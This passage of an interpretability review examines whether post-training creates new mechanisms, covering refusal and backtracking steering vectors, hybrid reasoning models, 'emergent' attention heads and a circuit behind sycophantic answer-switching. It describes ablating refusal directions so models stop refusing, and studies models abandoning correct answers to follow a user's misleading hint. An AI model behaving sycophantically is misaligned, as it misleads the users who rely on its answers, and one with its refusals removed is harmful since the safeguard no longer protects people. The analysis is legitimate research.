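An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that both models use the same direction u for refusal, while w, at right angles to it, represents the topic. Harmless requests have none of either. Post-training makes the refusal signal ten times stronger and raises the level needed for a refusal from 0.5 to 5, but creates nothing new:

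base direction = 1u + 3w
tuned direction = 10u + 3w

| Model and request | Intervention | Amount of u afterwards | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, harmful | Tuned direction ablated | −0.7 | No |
| Base, harmless | Tuned direction added | 10 | Yes |
| Tuned, harmful | Base direction ablated | 8.1 | Yes |
| Tuned, harmless | Base direction added | 1 | No |

Refusal directions transfer from the tuned model to the base model but not the reverse, as in Gemma, even though both models represent refusal in the same way. The cosine similarity between the two estimated directions is only 0.58. Part of the failure comes from adding the base direction at its natural length, as Du and colleagues did. Kissane and colleagues adjusted the steering strength in base models, and a fair test would also adjust it in tuned models.

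Comparing harmful requests that the base model refuses with similar ones that it answers would give a better estimate of the direction. At a refusal rate of 21%, collecting 128 refusals would take only about 600 harmful requests. If the resulting direction controls refusal in both models, the earlier attempt failed because the direction was poorly estimated.

A general rotation of the activations is unlikely in Llama 3.1, because truthfulness directions transferred almost perfectly at layer 12, next to the layer from which the refusal directions came. Any rotation would therefore have to affect refusal without affecting truthfulness. Whether to call the result a rotated representation or a new one is partly a matter of definition, but it still matters whether the base model can use the tuned direction.

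To argue that post-training added a new representation, researchers could take the tuned model's refusal direction, remove its component along a well-estimated refusal direction from the base model, and add the remainder to both models at a range of strengths. The remainder would be a good candidate if it makes the tuned model refuse but doesn't make the base model refuse at any strength that leaves its text coherent. LLaMA 1 and Vicuna would be the natural pair to try first, since removing Vicuna's refusal direction stopped Vicuna from refusing but had little effect on LLaMA 1.

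## Backtracking and other reasoning behaviours

Refusal directions taken from chat models also made the corresponding base models refuse. The result was different for *backtracking*, in which a model drops its current approach to a problem and tries another. Ward and colleagues computed a direction from the base model Llama-3.1-8B that causes backtracking only in a fine-tuned version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made this version by training Llama on answers from R1, its much larger reasoning model.

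### A direction from before the retry

The researchers collected the tuned model's answers to 300 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the sentences in which the model backtracked. Both models then read the same answers. From each model's activations at layer 10 of 32, the researchers computed a steering vector as a *difference of means*:

v = mean activation shortly before a backtracking sentence − mean activation at comparable positions in all the answers

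"Shortly before" means about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking sentence begins, which is usually near the start of the previous sentence. The word "Wait" that opens the retry has not yet appeared, so the vector can't simply record it. Vectors from this window also worked better than vectors computed with no offset.

The vector from the base model and the vector from the tuned model had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. The researchers added each of them to both models as the models wrote answers:

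| Vector computed from | Added to the base model | Added to the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |
| Tuned model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |

The two vectors had comparable effects in the tuned model. Several alternatives had much weaker effects there: the mean activation, random noise, a scaled-up copy of the current activation, and vectors for deduction and for setting up the problem. Noise did make the tuned model write "Wait" somewhat more often, and the text stayed coherent, so almost any disturbance may make this model retry. The base-derived vector doesn't work by directly promoting the word, since multiplying the vector by the matrix that turns activations into next-token scores did not favour "wait" or "but".

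Ward and colleagues write in a forum post that they are not sure what concept the direction represents. They looked into whether it might be uncertainty but got no clear result. A workshop lists the paper as *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models*, but the paper's own title has "Representations" instead of "Mechanisms". "Representations" fits the evidence better, because the experiment found a representation in the base model but no working mechanism.

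The cosine of 0.74 is weaker evidence of a shared concept than it looks. Both models read identical text, and one is a fine-tuned copy of the other, so their vectors for almost any property of that text might be similar. Comparing 0.74 with the cosine for an unrelated label, such as sentences that restate the problem, would show whether it is unusually high. The tuned vector may also represent something new, since its component perpendicular to the base vector is about 67% of its length.

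The measure of backtracking is also crude. Ward and colleagues used the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". In the tuned model without steering, GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences flagged by this method as backtracking, and the method flagged 65% of all the sentences GPT-4o gave that label. Under the strongest steering they checked, the first figure fell to 48%. The researchers also read flagged sentences themselves and judged about 83% to be real backtracking.

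All of these checks used the tuned model's text. A base model that wrote "No, that can't be right" and started again would score zero, so the method may have much less power in the base model than in the tuned one. The researchers also chose the offset and the layer by their effects in the tuned model, and a different layer might work better in the base model.

The direction is active on a large share of tokens and doesn't clearly track backtracking. The model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive, and sometimes the direction is active but the model doesn't backtrack afterwards. The experiment also covers only one pair of models.

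### Why the base model might not respond

If fine-tuning gave an old representation a new use, the base model should lack a *downstream circuit*, the later components that turn that representation into a retry. To test this, researchers could give both models the tuned model's answers, cut off just before a retry, and replace the base model's layer 10 activations with the tuned model's at every token. If the base model's later layers still give "Wait" a low probability, they probably lack the circuit. The researchers would need to check that the same layers predict ordinary text well from the tuned model's activations, because a general mismatch between the models could also prevent the retry.

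The circuit could instead be present in the base model but need several inputs. Ward and colleagues suspect that backtracking depends on a combination of directions, partly because their direction works at moderate strengths but not at small ones. The other directions may already be active in the tuned model, so that adding one more is enough, but inactive in the base model. If so, overwriting the whole activation would produce retries because it would supply the other directions too. Researchers could then overwrite only a few directions at a time to find out which ones the circuit needs.

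Another possibility is that the context was unsuitable. The base model may have been writing something like a textbook solution, in which authors rarely correct themselves partway through. Researchers could steer the base model while it continues a transcript of somebody thinking aloud, chosen to contain no retries that the model could copy. If the backtracking vector produced many more retries than random vectors of the same length, the base model would have the circuit, and the earlier context would simply not have elicited it.

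The context test takes the least effort of these, and it is worth trying first because the absence of backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B may be specific to that model, the prompts or the two keywords. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models already write self-corrections. They were studying training in the style of R1-Zero, a DeepSeek model trained by RL without SFT beforehand.

Models without reasoning training also backtrack, but less than reasoning models do. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found this in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, which compared five distilled versions of R1 with five other models on 100 tasks. Four of the five other models were instruction-tuned, so the comparison provides little evidence about base models.

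To test whether a base model's self-corrections rely on the same signal as the tuned model's, researchers could collect examples from the base model, compute a vector from the tokens just before each self-correction, and add it to both models. If the vector induced self-correction in both, the base model would have had a usable signal that the tuned model's answers did not reveal.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

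Ward and colleagues tested a single behaviour, but Venhoff and colleagues tried to rebuild a tuned model's whole performance from its base model, an approach they call *constructive model diffing*. Without changing the base model's weights, they added stand-ins for the mechanisms that carry out reasoning steps and for the rules that determine when those mechanisms act.

They first train a very small sparse dictionary on the tuned model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Its latents serve as categories of reasoning step. The smallest RL-trained model has ten categories, including "Answer Declarations" and "Arithmetic Computation".

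The base model then reads the tuned model's answers to 9,794 questions. At some tokens, the base model's most probable next token differs from the one in the answer. The researchers assign each of these disagreements to the category that is most active in the tuned model at that point. For each category c, they train a *category vector* V_c, along with a small network that sets its strength α from the base model's activation h:

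steered activation = h + α(h, c) · V_c

Training adjusts the vectors and the network so that the steered base model predicts the tuned model's token at the disagreements.

In the finished *hybrid model*, the base model writes the answer while the tuned model reads along. When the two disagree about the next token, the dictionary classifies the tuned model's activation, and the matching vector steers the base model. The score is the share of the performance gap that the hybrid closes:

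gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (tuned accuracy − base accuracy)

Venhoff and colleagues built hybrids for nine pairs of models. Four of the tuned models came from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, which its developers trained by RL directly from Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four others were distilled versions of R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained with both SFT and RL.

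The hybrids recovered roughly 76% of the gap for the RL-trained models and 11% for the distilled ones. Recovery in the larger distilled models was between 15% and 20%, so the smaller ones recovered very little. The four distilled pairs average about 8.5% over all three maths benchmarks, and the average rises to 11% if one benchmark is left out or QwQ-32B is included. Both averages are far below the figure for the RL-trained models.

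In one example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B answered a problem incorrectly without steering. With steering on about 12% of tokens, it first estimated 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried some particular values and found the correct answer, 17. The steering categories in this answer included calculation and problem decomposition, but none was for retrying. The sentence that starts the retry contains neither "wait" nor "hmm", so Ward and colleagues' measure would have missed it. One selected example can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a base model can backtrack in words that a keyword search wouldn't find.

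### How much the tuned model contributes

The hybrid gets information about likely errors from the tuned model, as well as timing. The two models often disagree because the base model is about to make a mistake, so a disagreement indicates that the base model's next token may be wrong.

Suppose a problem has ten steps, and the base model's first choice is right 90% of the time at each step. It solves the whole problem about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Now suppose the tuned model flags every wrong step, and the base model's second choice is right half the time. The success rate per step rises to 95%, and the rate for the whole problem rises to about 60%. If the tuned model gets each step right 98% of the time, and so solves about 82% of such problems, the hybrid has recovered about 53% of the gap, even though the base model can't detect its own mistakes and no vector has activated a reasoning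 mechanism.

Researchers could measure this contribution by using the base model's second-ranked token at every disagreement, without steering. If that closed most of the gap for the RL-trained models, the hybrids would provide little evidence about mechanisms in the base model. They would still show that the base model usually ranked the right token near the top.

### From the 2025 version to the 2026 conclusion

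The first version of the paper by Venhoff and colleagues, from October 2025, did not draw the line between RL and distillation. It concluded that reasoning models in general learn when to use mechanisms that the base model already has, and suggested that distillation may mostly teach timing as well. Its results on MATH500, a set of competition problems, supported this for the larger models:

| Base model | Tuned model | Base | Hybrid | Tuned | Gap recovered |
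|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1 distillation | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1 distillation | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1 distillation | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1 distillation | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The two larger distilled models recovered more than half of the gap here, compared with 15–20% in the 2026 version. Both versions use the same base model and tuned model, so much of the difference must come from how the hybrid was built.

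The 2025 hybrid used a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, whereas the 2026 hybrid used a bare question-and-answer prompt. The 2025 hybrid also had a general *bias vector*, trained on random samples of the tuned model's answers. At each steered token, it tried several strengths and kept the result to which the tuned model assigned the highest probability. In 2026, Venhoff and colleagues trained only the category vectors and the network that sets their strength. The 2025 figures may therefore be too high, because the tuned model helped to choose the tokens. The 2026 figures may be too low, because the construction is weaker.

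In the 2025 version's tests on the QwQ-32B hybrid, the bias vector alone raised the base model's score from 63.4% to 76.8%, which is 13.4 of the 21 points that the full hybrid gained. Adding the category vectors at random moments raised the score to 77.8%, so correct timing was worth 6.6 points, or a little under a third of the gain. The bias vector, which constantly pushes the model towards the style of a reasoning model, therefore contributed more than timing did. This fits poorly with the claim in the paper's title that such models learn "when".

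The claim about distillation grew stronger over time. An earlier abstract for the 2026 conference version concluded that distillation "affects the mechanisms themselves". It counted five RL-trained models, apparently including QwQ-32B. The final abstract moves one model into a mixed category and concludes that distillation "installs new ones". According to a summary for general readers, training must have taught the distilled models "genuinely new skills" because the reconstruction failed for them. This inference from a failed search depends on the hybrid's detection power.

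### Does distillation install new mechanisms?

The best evidence for this comes from Qwen2.5-32B, the only base model that appears in more than one pair. The same procedure recovers far more of the gap when the tuned model is Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B than when it is the distilled version of R1. The procedure can therefore succeed with this base model, so the low recovery with the distilled version is not due to a general resistance to steering. The vectors were also trained on the tuned model's own answers, so their failure is stronger evidence than the failure of a method without this advantage.

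Other methods give similar evidence. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites circuit analyses by Park and colleagues in which SFT and distillation produce a group of new attention heads, while a common form of RL activates far fewer. A student model could also plausibly learn something new from a teacher as large as R1, which has 671 billion parameters in total.

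But the RL-trained models are a poor positive control for the distilled ones, because their text developed from the base model's own answers and is much closer than R1's to what the base model would write. In the 32-billion-parameter pairs, the hybrid had to steer about 23% of tokens for the distilled model and about 12% for the RL-trained one. The corrections for the distilled model may also be harder. If the base model gives the tuned model's token a probability of 20%, its loss on that token is about 1.6 nats. At 0.1%, the loss is about 6.9 nats, and a steering vector has to change the prediction much more.

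This also weakens a second finding that Venhoff and colleagues present as independent support. They report that category vectors reach a far lower loss when the categories come from models trained only with RL. Unfamiliar wording would produce both high loss and low recovery, even if the base model could already carry out every reasoning step the wording expresses.

This way of building the vectors may also have suited the distilled models badly. For the 14-billion-parameter distilled model on MATH500, 82% of the steering used a category for restating the problem and 17% used one for "metacognitive markers". A base model won't get much better at competition maths by restating the problem. The training answers also stopped at 2,048 tokens, and distilled models often write much longer answers, so the vectors may have been trained on few late checks and retries.

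A low recovery can be less than a good prompt would achieve. If the gap is about 27 points, as in the 2025 results for Qwen2.5-32B, recovering 15–20% of it would add 4 or 5 points. In the 2025 version, a bias vector alone added 13.4 points to the same base model, though with a different tuned model as the target. So 4 or 5 points is unlikely to be the most this base model can gain without new mechanisms.

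Other studies suggest that distillation mostly reuses abilities the base model already has. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* uses crosscoders and concludes that SFT repurposes the base model's reasoning features, though crosscoders can also make new features look shared. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites work showing that a small set of good examples is often enough for distillation, and that models can learn from examples with factual errors. A student that needs so few examples probably has most of the skill already. However, the paper also cites cases in which students fail to learn from overly complex answers. A later survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), also describes mixed evidence, with several studies finding that SFT mainly reshapes behaviour and another arguing that it mainly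 adds knowledge of the task.

Ward and colleagues' experiment and the hybrid experiments both used Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version. Ward and colleagues' result suggests that distillation reused a direction from the base model, while the hybrid result suggests that it added a mechanism. Both could be right if the base model already had the direction and distillation added the circuit that reads it. But both results depend on failing to steer the base model with added vectors, so they could have missed the same thing.

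Researchers could separate the effect of distillation from the effect of the teacher's text by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on correct answers written by Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which was made by applying RL to the same base model. If a hybrid recovered about as much of the gap for this distilled model as it does for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, the low recovery for models distilled from R1 would be due to R1's text or abilities, not to distillation itself.

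A complementary test would keep R1 as the teacher but train the student on text the student wrote itself, instead of on R1's. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) describes this method, called *on-policy distillation*. If a student trained this way had high recovery, the foreign wording of R1's text would probably explain the earlier low recovery. If recovery stayed low, the case that R1 had taught its student a new mechanism would be much stronger.

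### When a trained vector adds an ability

The category vectors in the successful hybrids are optimised, so they may supply part of an ability instead of revealing one the base model already has.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, froze the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used RL to train one vector added at each layer, the same at every token. A program rewarded the model for correct answers to maths problems. The vectors contain about 100,000 numbers in total, compared with more than 7 billion weights in the model. Training them raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, almost as high as the 43.8% from training all the weights.

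More than a third of that gain may come from less erratic writing rather than better reasoning. The starting score of 14.3% comes from sampling tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. The same model, before fine-tuning, scored 24.8% when it always wrote its most probable token.

The researchers also trained vectors at one layer at a time, which made them easier to interpret. The vector at the last layer mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. Putting "To" at the end of the prompt, with no vector, improved the untrained model by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. A single short word can't contain a method for solving equations, so this is a clear case of elicitation. The word presumably starts a sentence like "To solve this, we first...", after which the model uses abilities it already had.

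Vectors in the middle layers are harder to classify. The best of them reached about 40% by itself, compared with 29.4% for the last-layer vector. Sinii and colleagues leave how they work to future research. They note that researchers widely regard steering vectors as "feature amplifiers", which strengthen existing computations rather than introduce new ones. That description fits the last-layer vector well, but it is still an assumption for the middle layers.

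The vectors also transfer between related models. The researchers scored each transfer as a fraction of the gain that the receiving model got from its own vectors. Vectors trained on the Llama-3.1-8B base model scored 0.74 in its Instruct version, while those trained on the Instruct version scored 0.28 in the base model. The two sizes of Qwen2.5 they tested show the same pattern. This may be because the Instruct models already start their answers in a useful way, so their vectors don't learn to supply that start, which the base models also need. If so, weak transfer into the base model is little evidence that it lacks the relevant computation.

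The training signal also matters, because a reward conveys only whether an answer was correct, whereas Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors on the tuned model's tokens, including worked answers to 5,000 competition problems (none in MATH500). The network that sets the vectors' strength has about 2.6 million weights for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The vectors are unlikely to store solutions, because each one is used for thousands of different tokens. But the vectors and the network together could have learned some of the tuned model's patterns, such as when to switch from calculating to checking.

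Training without any reasoning text removes this source of new content. *Resa* does this with 1.5-billion-parameter models, using a sparse dictionary to guide SFT on questions and verified answers. For certain base models, the method keeps more than 97% of the RL-trained counterpart's performance. This result favours elicitation, because the models had no written reasoning to imitate. However, the dictionary was trained on a source model's activations, so it may have transferred some of that model's abilities.

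A constant steering vector offers a cleaner test of backtracking, because it is the same whether or not the last step was right. Researchers could train such a vector on the Llama-3.1-8B base model with rewards for correct answers, then give the steered model partial solutions, half of which contain a mistake in the last line. If the model retries equally often in both halves, the vector has only made it output "wait". If it retries much more often after the mistakes, the ability to detect them must come from the base model's own weights. Sinii and colleagues already trained vectors on this base model for their transfer experiment, so most of the work would be writing the partial solutions.

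## Attention heads said to arise in post-training

Attention heads are easy to list and compare, so researchers often look among them for new mechanisms. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) extracted circuits from models before and after reasoning training. They called a head "emergent" if it was in the tuned model's circuit but not in the baseline's. Their results are the source of the earlier claim that distillation and SFT produce many new heads and RL far fewer. On problems from AIME 2024, a US maths contest, the circuit of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B contained 56 heads. The version distilled from R1 had 32 emergent heads, and a version trained with SFT had 34. Two versions trained with GRPO, a form of RL that compares several answers to the same question, had 19 and 20.

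### How a head enters a circuit

To extract a circuit, Park and colleagues give a model a "clean" text and a "corrupted" one, and score every connection from a component u to a later component v:

score(u → v) = ( output of u on clean text − output of u on corrupted text ) · average gradient at v

The gradient estimates how strongly a small change in v's input would change the model's prediction, and the researchers average it over 100 steps between the two texts. A connection therefore scores highly if u's output differs between the texts and the prediction is sensitive to that difference in v's input. The researchers keep the 5,000 highest-scoring connections and discard those below a threshold. A head is in the circuit if any of its connections remain.

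A cut-off like this can make a small change look like a new head. In the made-up example below, the method ranks heads directly and keeps the top three.

| Head | Baseline score | In baseline circuit? | Tuned score | In tuned circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | Yes | 9.0 | Yes |
| B | 6.0 | Yes | 9.0 | Yes |
| C | 5.0 | Yes | 5.0 | No |
| D | 4.8 | No | 5.1 | Yes |
| E | 0.1 | No | 3.0 | No |

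The comparison classes head D as emergent, although its score rose by only 6%. Head C drops out of the circuit with no change in its score. Head E is the best candidate for a new mechanism because its score rose thirtyfold, but the comparison does not identify it as emergent.

Park and colleagues also use a continuous measure, the difference between a head's importance after and before training divided by the sum of the two. They compute it only from connections that survive the threshold, so Head D's baseline importance would count as zero and the measure would be 1, its maximum. With the full scores, and leaving out a rescaling step, it would be (5.1 − 4.8) / (5.1 + 4.8), or about 0.03.

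Heads near the cut-off might also explain some of the turnover during GRPO, when heads entered and left the circuit from one checkpoint to the next. The researchers interpret this turnover as a search guided by reward, because the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward. They could find out how much of it is noise by extracting the circuit twice from the same checkpoint, using different problems, and counting how many heads "emerge" between the two extractions.

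The two circuits also come from different texts. The clean text is the start of an answer in each model's own style, such as "To determine the molecular" for the baseline and "Okay, so I have this problem" for a reasoning model. A head that responds to informal first-person text could appear only in the reasoning model's circuit, even if the two models had identical weights.

The paper's results for Qwen3-8B suggest that the prompt can have a large effect. This model has a thinking mode that the prompt turns on or off. Its circuit contained many more heads with thinking off than with thinking on. The weights were the same both times, so training can't have created the extra heads. Using the same texts for both models in the main comparison would remove this problem.

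Even then, the comparison would not show what a base model lacks, because the baselines had already been through post-training. The appendix lists them as the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Math.

### Turning the heads off

To check that the emergent heads matter, Park and colleagues set the outputs of about 5 to 10 of them to zero. They compared this with ablating heads found only in the baseline's circuit. These are the results for the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, where AMC is an easier maths contest and GPQA a set of graduate-level science questions:

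| Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 26.6% | 66.2% | 18.6% |
| Emergent heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 59.0% | 17.1% |
| Baseline-only heads | 30.0% | 23.3% | 53.0% | 12.1% |

The emergent heads mattered more on AIME, and the baseline-only heads mattered more on the other two tests. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the drop from 30.0% to 26.6% is one problem. In the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, ablating the emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3% but lowered the AMC score from 81.9% to 78.3%.

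Setting a head's output to zero (zero ablation) can also do damage unrelated to the head's role, because later layers rarely receive a zero from it. Replacing the output with its average is less disruptive. In a pilot on the smaller distilled model, averaging five emergent heads lowered the AMC score from about 60% to about 50%, and averaging five baseline heads did the same. Park and colleagues kept zero ablation because averaging hardly separated the two groups. But if the groups differ only under zero ablation, the difference may come from how the model responds to unusual inputs.

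Even a clear drop would show only that the tuned model uses the heads. Showing that they are new also requires evidence that the baseline doesn't use them. If a head does nothing in the baseline, multiplying its output by 1.3 should have no effect there. When the researchers did this with heads that had supposedly emerged in SFT, the baseline's score on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to zero, and its score on MATH, a larger set of problems, rose from 56.0% to 58.2%. Halving the output of heads that had supposedly emerged in GRPO raised the MATH score to 63.0%. Some of these changes may be noise, but they are evidence against the heads having been inactive before training.

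### Patching activations from one model into another

An earlier study reached the opposite conclusion. In 2024, Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning had improved a circuit the base model already used for *entity tracking*, the ability to remember, for example, which box holds the apple after reading a list of boxes and their contents. They used *cross-model activation patching*, which copies a component's activation from one model into a related model running the same prompt. If copying a tuned head's output into the base model brings the base model's accuracy closer to the tuned model's, that output carries part of the improvement.

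Park and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the task and the training method differ. That may be right, since reasoning training changes a model's answers far more than improving entity tracking does. But the studies also measured different things. Cross-model patching measures how much better a head's output has become, while comparing circuit lists shows only whether the head crossed a cut-off.

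Researchers could fairly easily apply the older method to the newer claim. They would run the distilled model on its own solutions and replace the outputs of its 32 emergent heads with the outputs of the same heads in the base model on the same text. If the distilled model's predictions barely changed, the base model's heads would already do what the emergent heads do. If the predictions became much worse, researchers would still need to find out whether the heads themselves had changed or only their inputs.

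### Heads that follow a misleading hint

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used several interventions to test whether certain attention heads arise in post-training. They studied a form of sycophancy in which a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, but switches to option B when the user adds "I think the answer is B". Researchers often blame this on preference training, because human raters can prefer answers that agree with them.

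Gupta and colleagues used four kinds of misleading cue:

- a wrong answer suggested by the user
- a fake earlier answer attributed to the model
- an irrelevant fact about a wrong option
- a worked example in which the same question has a wrong label

They looked for the heads responsible by patching. For each question on which a cue changed the answer, they replaced one head's output at the last token of the prompt with its output on the same prompt without the cue, and checked whether the correct answer returned. They ranked the heads this way and then patched the best eight together on other cases. In the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, this reversed 92%, 85% and 69% of the changed answers. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. (In Llama, a fifth of the test cases had also helped to select the heads.)

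The four cues rely largely on the same heads. When the researchers selected heads without using one kind of cue, those heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the changes that cue caused in the two models they tested. The eight heads reversed only 44% in Qwen 2.5 14B.

No single head was necessary for the switching. In four of five models, ablating the most influential of 40 to 50 candidate heads reduced the switching by at most one percentage point more than ablating a random head did. Ablating heads one at a time would therefore have revealed almost nothing, although eight heads together account for most of the effect. Single-head ablation can be expected to miss effects in this way when heads compensate for each other.

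### Why tuning seems to add the bias

A natural way to test whether post-training adds this behaviour is to give the base and tuned models the same chat prompts and count how often each switches. The percentages in the table below are shares of the questions that both models answered correctly without a cue.

| Model | Chat format: base | Chat format: tuned | Plain text: base | Plain text: tuned |
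|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 62% | 70% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 37% | 71% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 48% | 75% | 58% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19% | 77% | 33% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 15% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 21% | 15% | 25% | 8% |

In chat format, the base versions of the first four models got only 11% to 16% of questions right without a cue. A score of zero for bias here mostly shows that the base model can't do the test, even though it makes tuning seem to create the bias. For example, a model that always answered "A" would get some questions right and never switch, so it would look perfectly resistant to cues.

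In plain text, which both versions can read, the increase reverses or disappears in three of the four models. Tuning significantly reduces switching in four of the six models overall. Only OLMo 2 still shows an increase, and that increase is no longer statistically significant when Gupta and colleagues score the text the model writes instead of the probabilities it gives the option letters.

The prompt format produced the apparent increase in those three models, and it may also explain some of the latents on chat-template tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Checking whether the base model can do the task without the cue is easy and would have exposed the problem here.

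The plain-text result shows that the base models have the behaviour, but not that they produce it with the same heads, and Gupta and colleagues did not patch individual heads in base models in plain text. They did reset the most effective attention layer to its output without the cue, which removed an average of 51% of the switching in base models and 54% in tuned ones. However, the most effective layer was the same in both versions for only three of the five models.

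### Eight turns of ordinary conversation

Getting the base model to switch in chat format without changing its weights gives better evidence about the heads. Gupta and colleagues put eight generic user-assistant exchanges before each question. On questions where a tuned model switches, the Llama 3.1 8B base model then chose the cued option on 69% of cued prompts, up from 22%.

The researchers then patched six heads identified in the Instruct model. This reversed 53% of the switches that the conversation had caused in the base model, compared with at most 7% for random sets of heads. Much of the effect therefore already depends on these heads under the base model's own weights.

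The exchanges probably did not create the behaviour, because they contained no misleading cues for an assistant to give in to. They may instead have made the prompt look like a conversation in which an assistant answers questions, which the base model could already continue.

A second experiment tested whether the conversational form matters. It used 383 prompts chosen without looking at any model's answers, and wrote the same eight exchanges either as chat turns or as plain question-and-answer pairs without chat roles:

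| Version of Llama 3.1 8B and prompt | Correct without a cue | Share of those that switch with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 48% | 77% |
| Base, chat format | 3% | 0% |
| Base, chat format, after eight chat turns | 25% | 46% |
| Base, chat format, after the same text without roles | 14% | 0% |
| After SFT, chat format | 56% | 63% |

The chat turns also made the base model better at answering, so switching may have risen partly because the model could do the task at all. On the 41 prompts that the base model answered correctly after either version of the text, it switched in 19 cases after the chat turns and in none after the plain pairs. These 41 prompts came from only 11 questions, and the researchers had not planned this comparison.

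They also tried chat turns in which a user states a false fact and the assistant agrees or corrects it. The base model almost never switched, but it answered only 3% to 5% of questions correctly without a cue. Because that accuracy is so low, the null result can't show whether chat roles alone are enough. The original chat comparison had the same problem, so it could not show that base models resist cues.

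### Two hundred examples without cues

Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading cue. The resulting model chose the cued option on 86% to 94% of the test prompts, compared with 80% for a model trained on the full set of 939,000 SFT examples. When they fine-tuned the base model on 200 code examples instead, it chose the cued option on 81% to 91% of the prompts.

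The small training runs adjusted about 42 million parameters, easily enough to store a new behaviour. The better argument against the runs having installed the behaviour is that the training text contained no examples of it. The effect also depended on the same eight heads. Patching them reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers in the models trained on generic examples and 37% to 58% in those trained on code, compared with at most 4% for random heads.

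Adding a direction to the base model's activations can produce much of the same effect. The researchers took the base model's mean activation at the last token with the eight chat turns and subtracted its mean without them. Adding the resulting direction at one layer raised the share of cued answers from 18% to as much as 62%, while a random direction had no effect. This direction comes entirely from the base model, so it can't have carried anything over from SFT. A direction computed from the SFT model's activations raised the share to 87%, but it could in principle have supplied some of what SFT had taught.

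In this case, the base model seems to have had the circuit and lacked only the trigger in chat format. The result is specific to multiple choice, though. When the models answered trivia questions in their own words, patching the circuit's heads reversed 16% of the changes in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 7%, compared with 5% for the best random set of heads. Most of the sycophancy in free answers must therefore have another cause, which post-training might have created.

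### Copying the weights of a head

If post-training had changed these heads to make the model follow cues, restoring their original weights should weaken that behavior. Gupta and colleagues tested this with *weight copying*, replacing the query and output weights of six heads in a tuned model with those of its base model. The query weights help determine which tokens a head attends to, and the output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream.

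Copying in the old weights barely changed the results. An SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B chose the cued option on 80% of prompts with its own weights and on 81% to 82% with the old ones. Gemma 2 2B's rate fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%. Copying an entire attention layer also had little effect.

As a positive control, the researchers copied weights in the other direction, from early layers of the SFT model into the base model. Copying the MLPs of the first two layers raised the share of cued answers from 21% to 57%. Copying all of the first 12 layers raised it to 90%, so weight copying can change this behaviour.

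This control is much easier to pass than the test it supports. It shows that copying two MLPs or 12 whole layers has a detectable effect, but six heads contain far fewer weights. A closer control would start from a base model and train only the query and output weights of those six heads to follow cues. If restoring their original weights then removed the behaviour, a null result in an ordinary tuned model would be stronger evidence.

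Another limit of copying a head between models is that the copied head still takes its inputs from the receiving model. Suppose a head passes on whatever earlier layers have marked as important, and its base and tuned versions follow exactly the same rule. If post-training taught the earlier layers to mark the user's suggestion, the tuned model would follow suggestions even with the base model's head. Post-training would then have created an essential part of the mechanism without changing what the head does.

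Cross-model activation patching has the opposite limit. A head's activation depends on earlier layers, so patching it also transfers their effects. If patching a head's activation changes the answer but copying its weights does not, the relevant difference is probably in those earlier layers. Gupta and colleagues therefore claim only that post-training did not build the circuit they identified, and accept that it may have changed other parts of the model.

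### Swapping attention between checkpoints

In the final experiments, Gupta and colleagues compared two tuned checkpoints, one after DPO and the next after RL. They measured how much a cue raises the probability of the option it names. This effect was larger after RL in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Most increases were modest, between about 1 and 12 percentage points.

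To find the source, the researchers ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and recorded their *attention patterns*, the weights that determine how much each token takes from each earlier one. They then reran one checkpoint with the other's patterns in six middle layers and measured how far its behaviour moved:

M = (effect after the swap − own effect) / (other checkpoint's effect − own effect)

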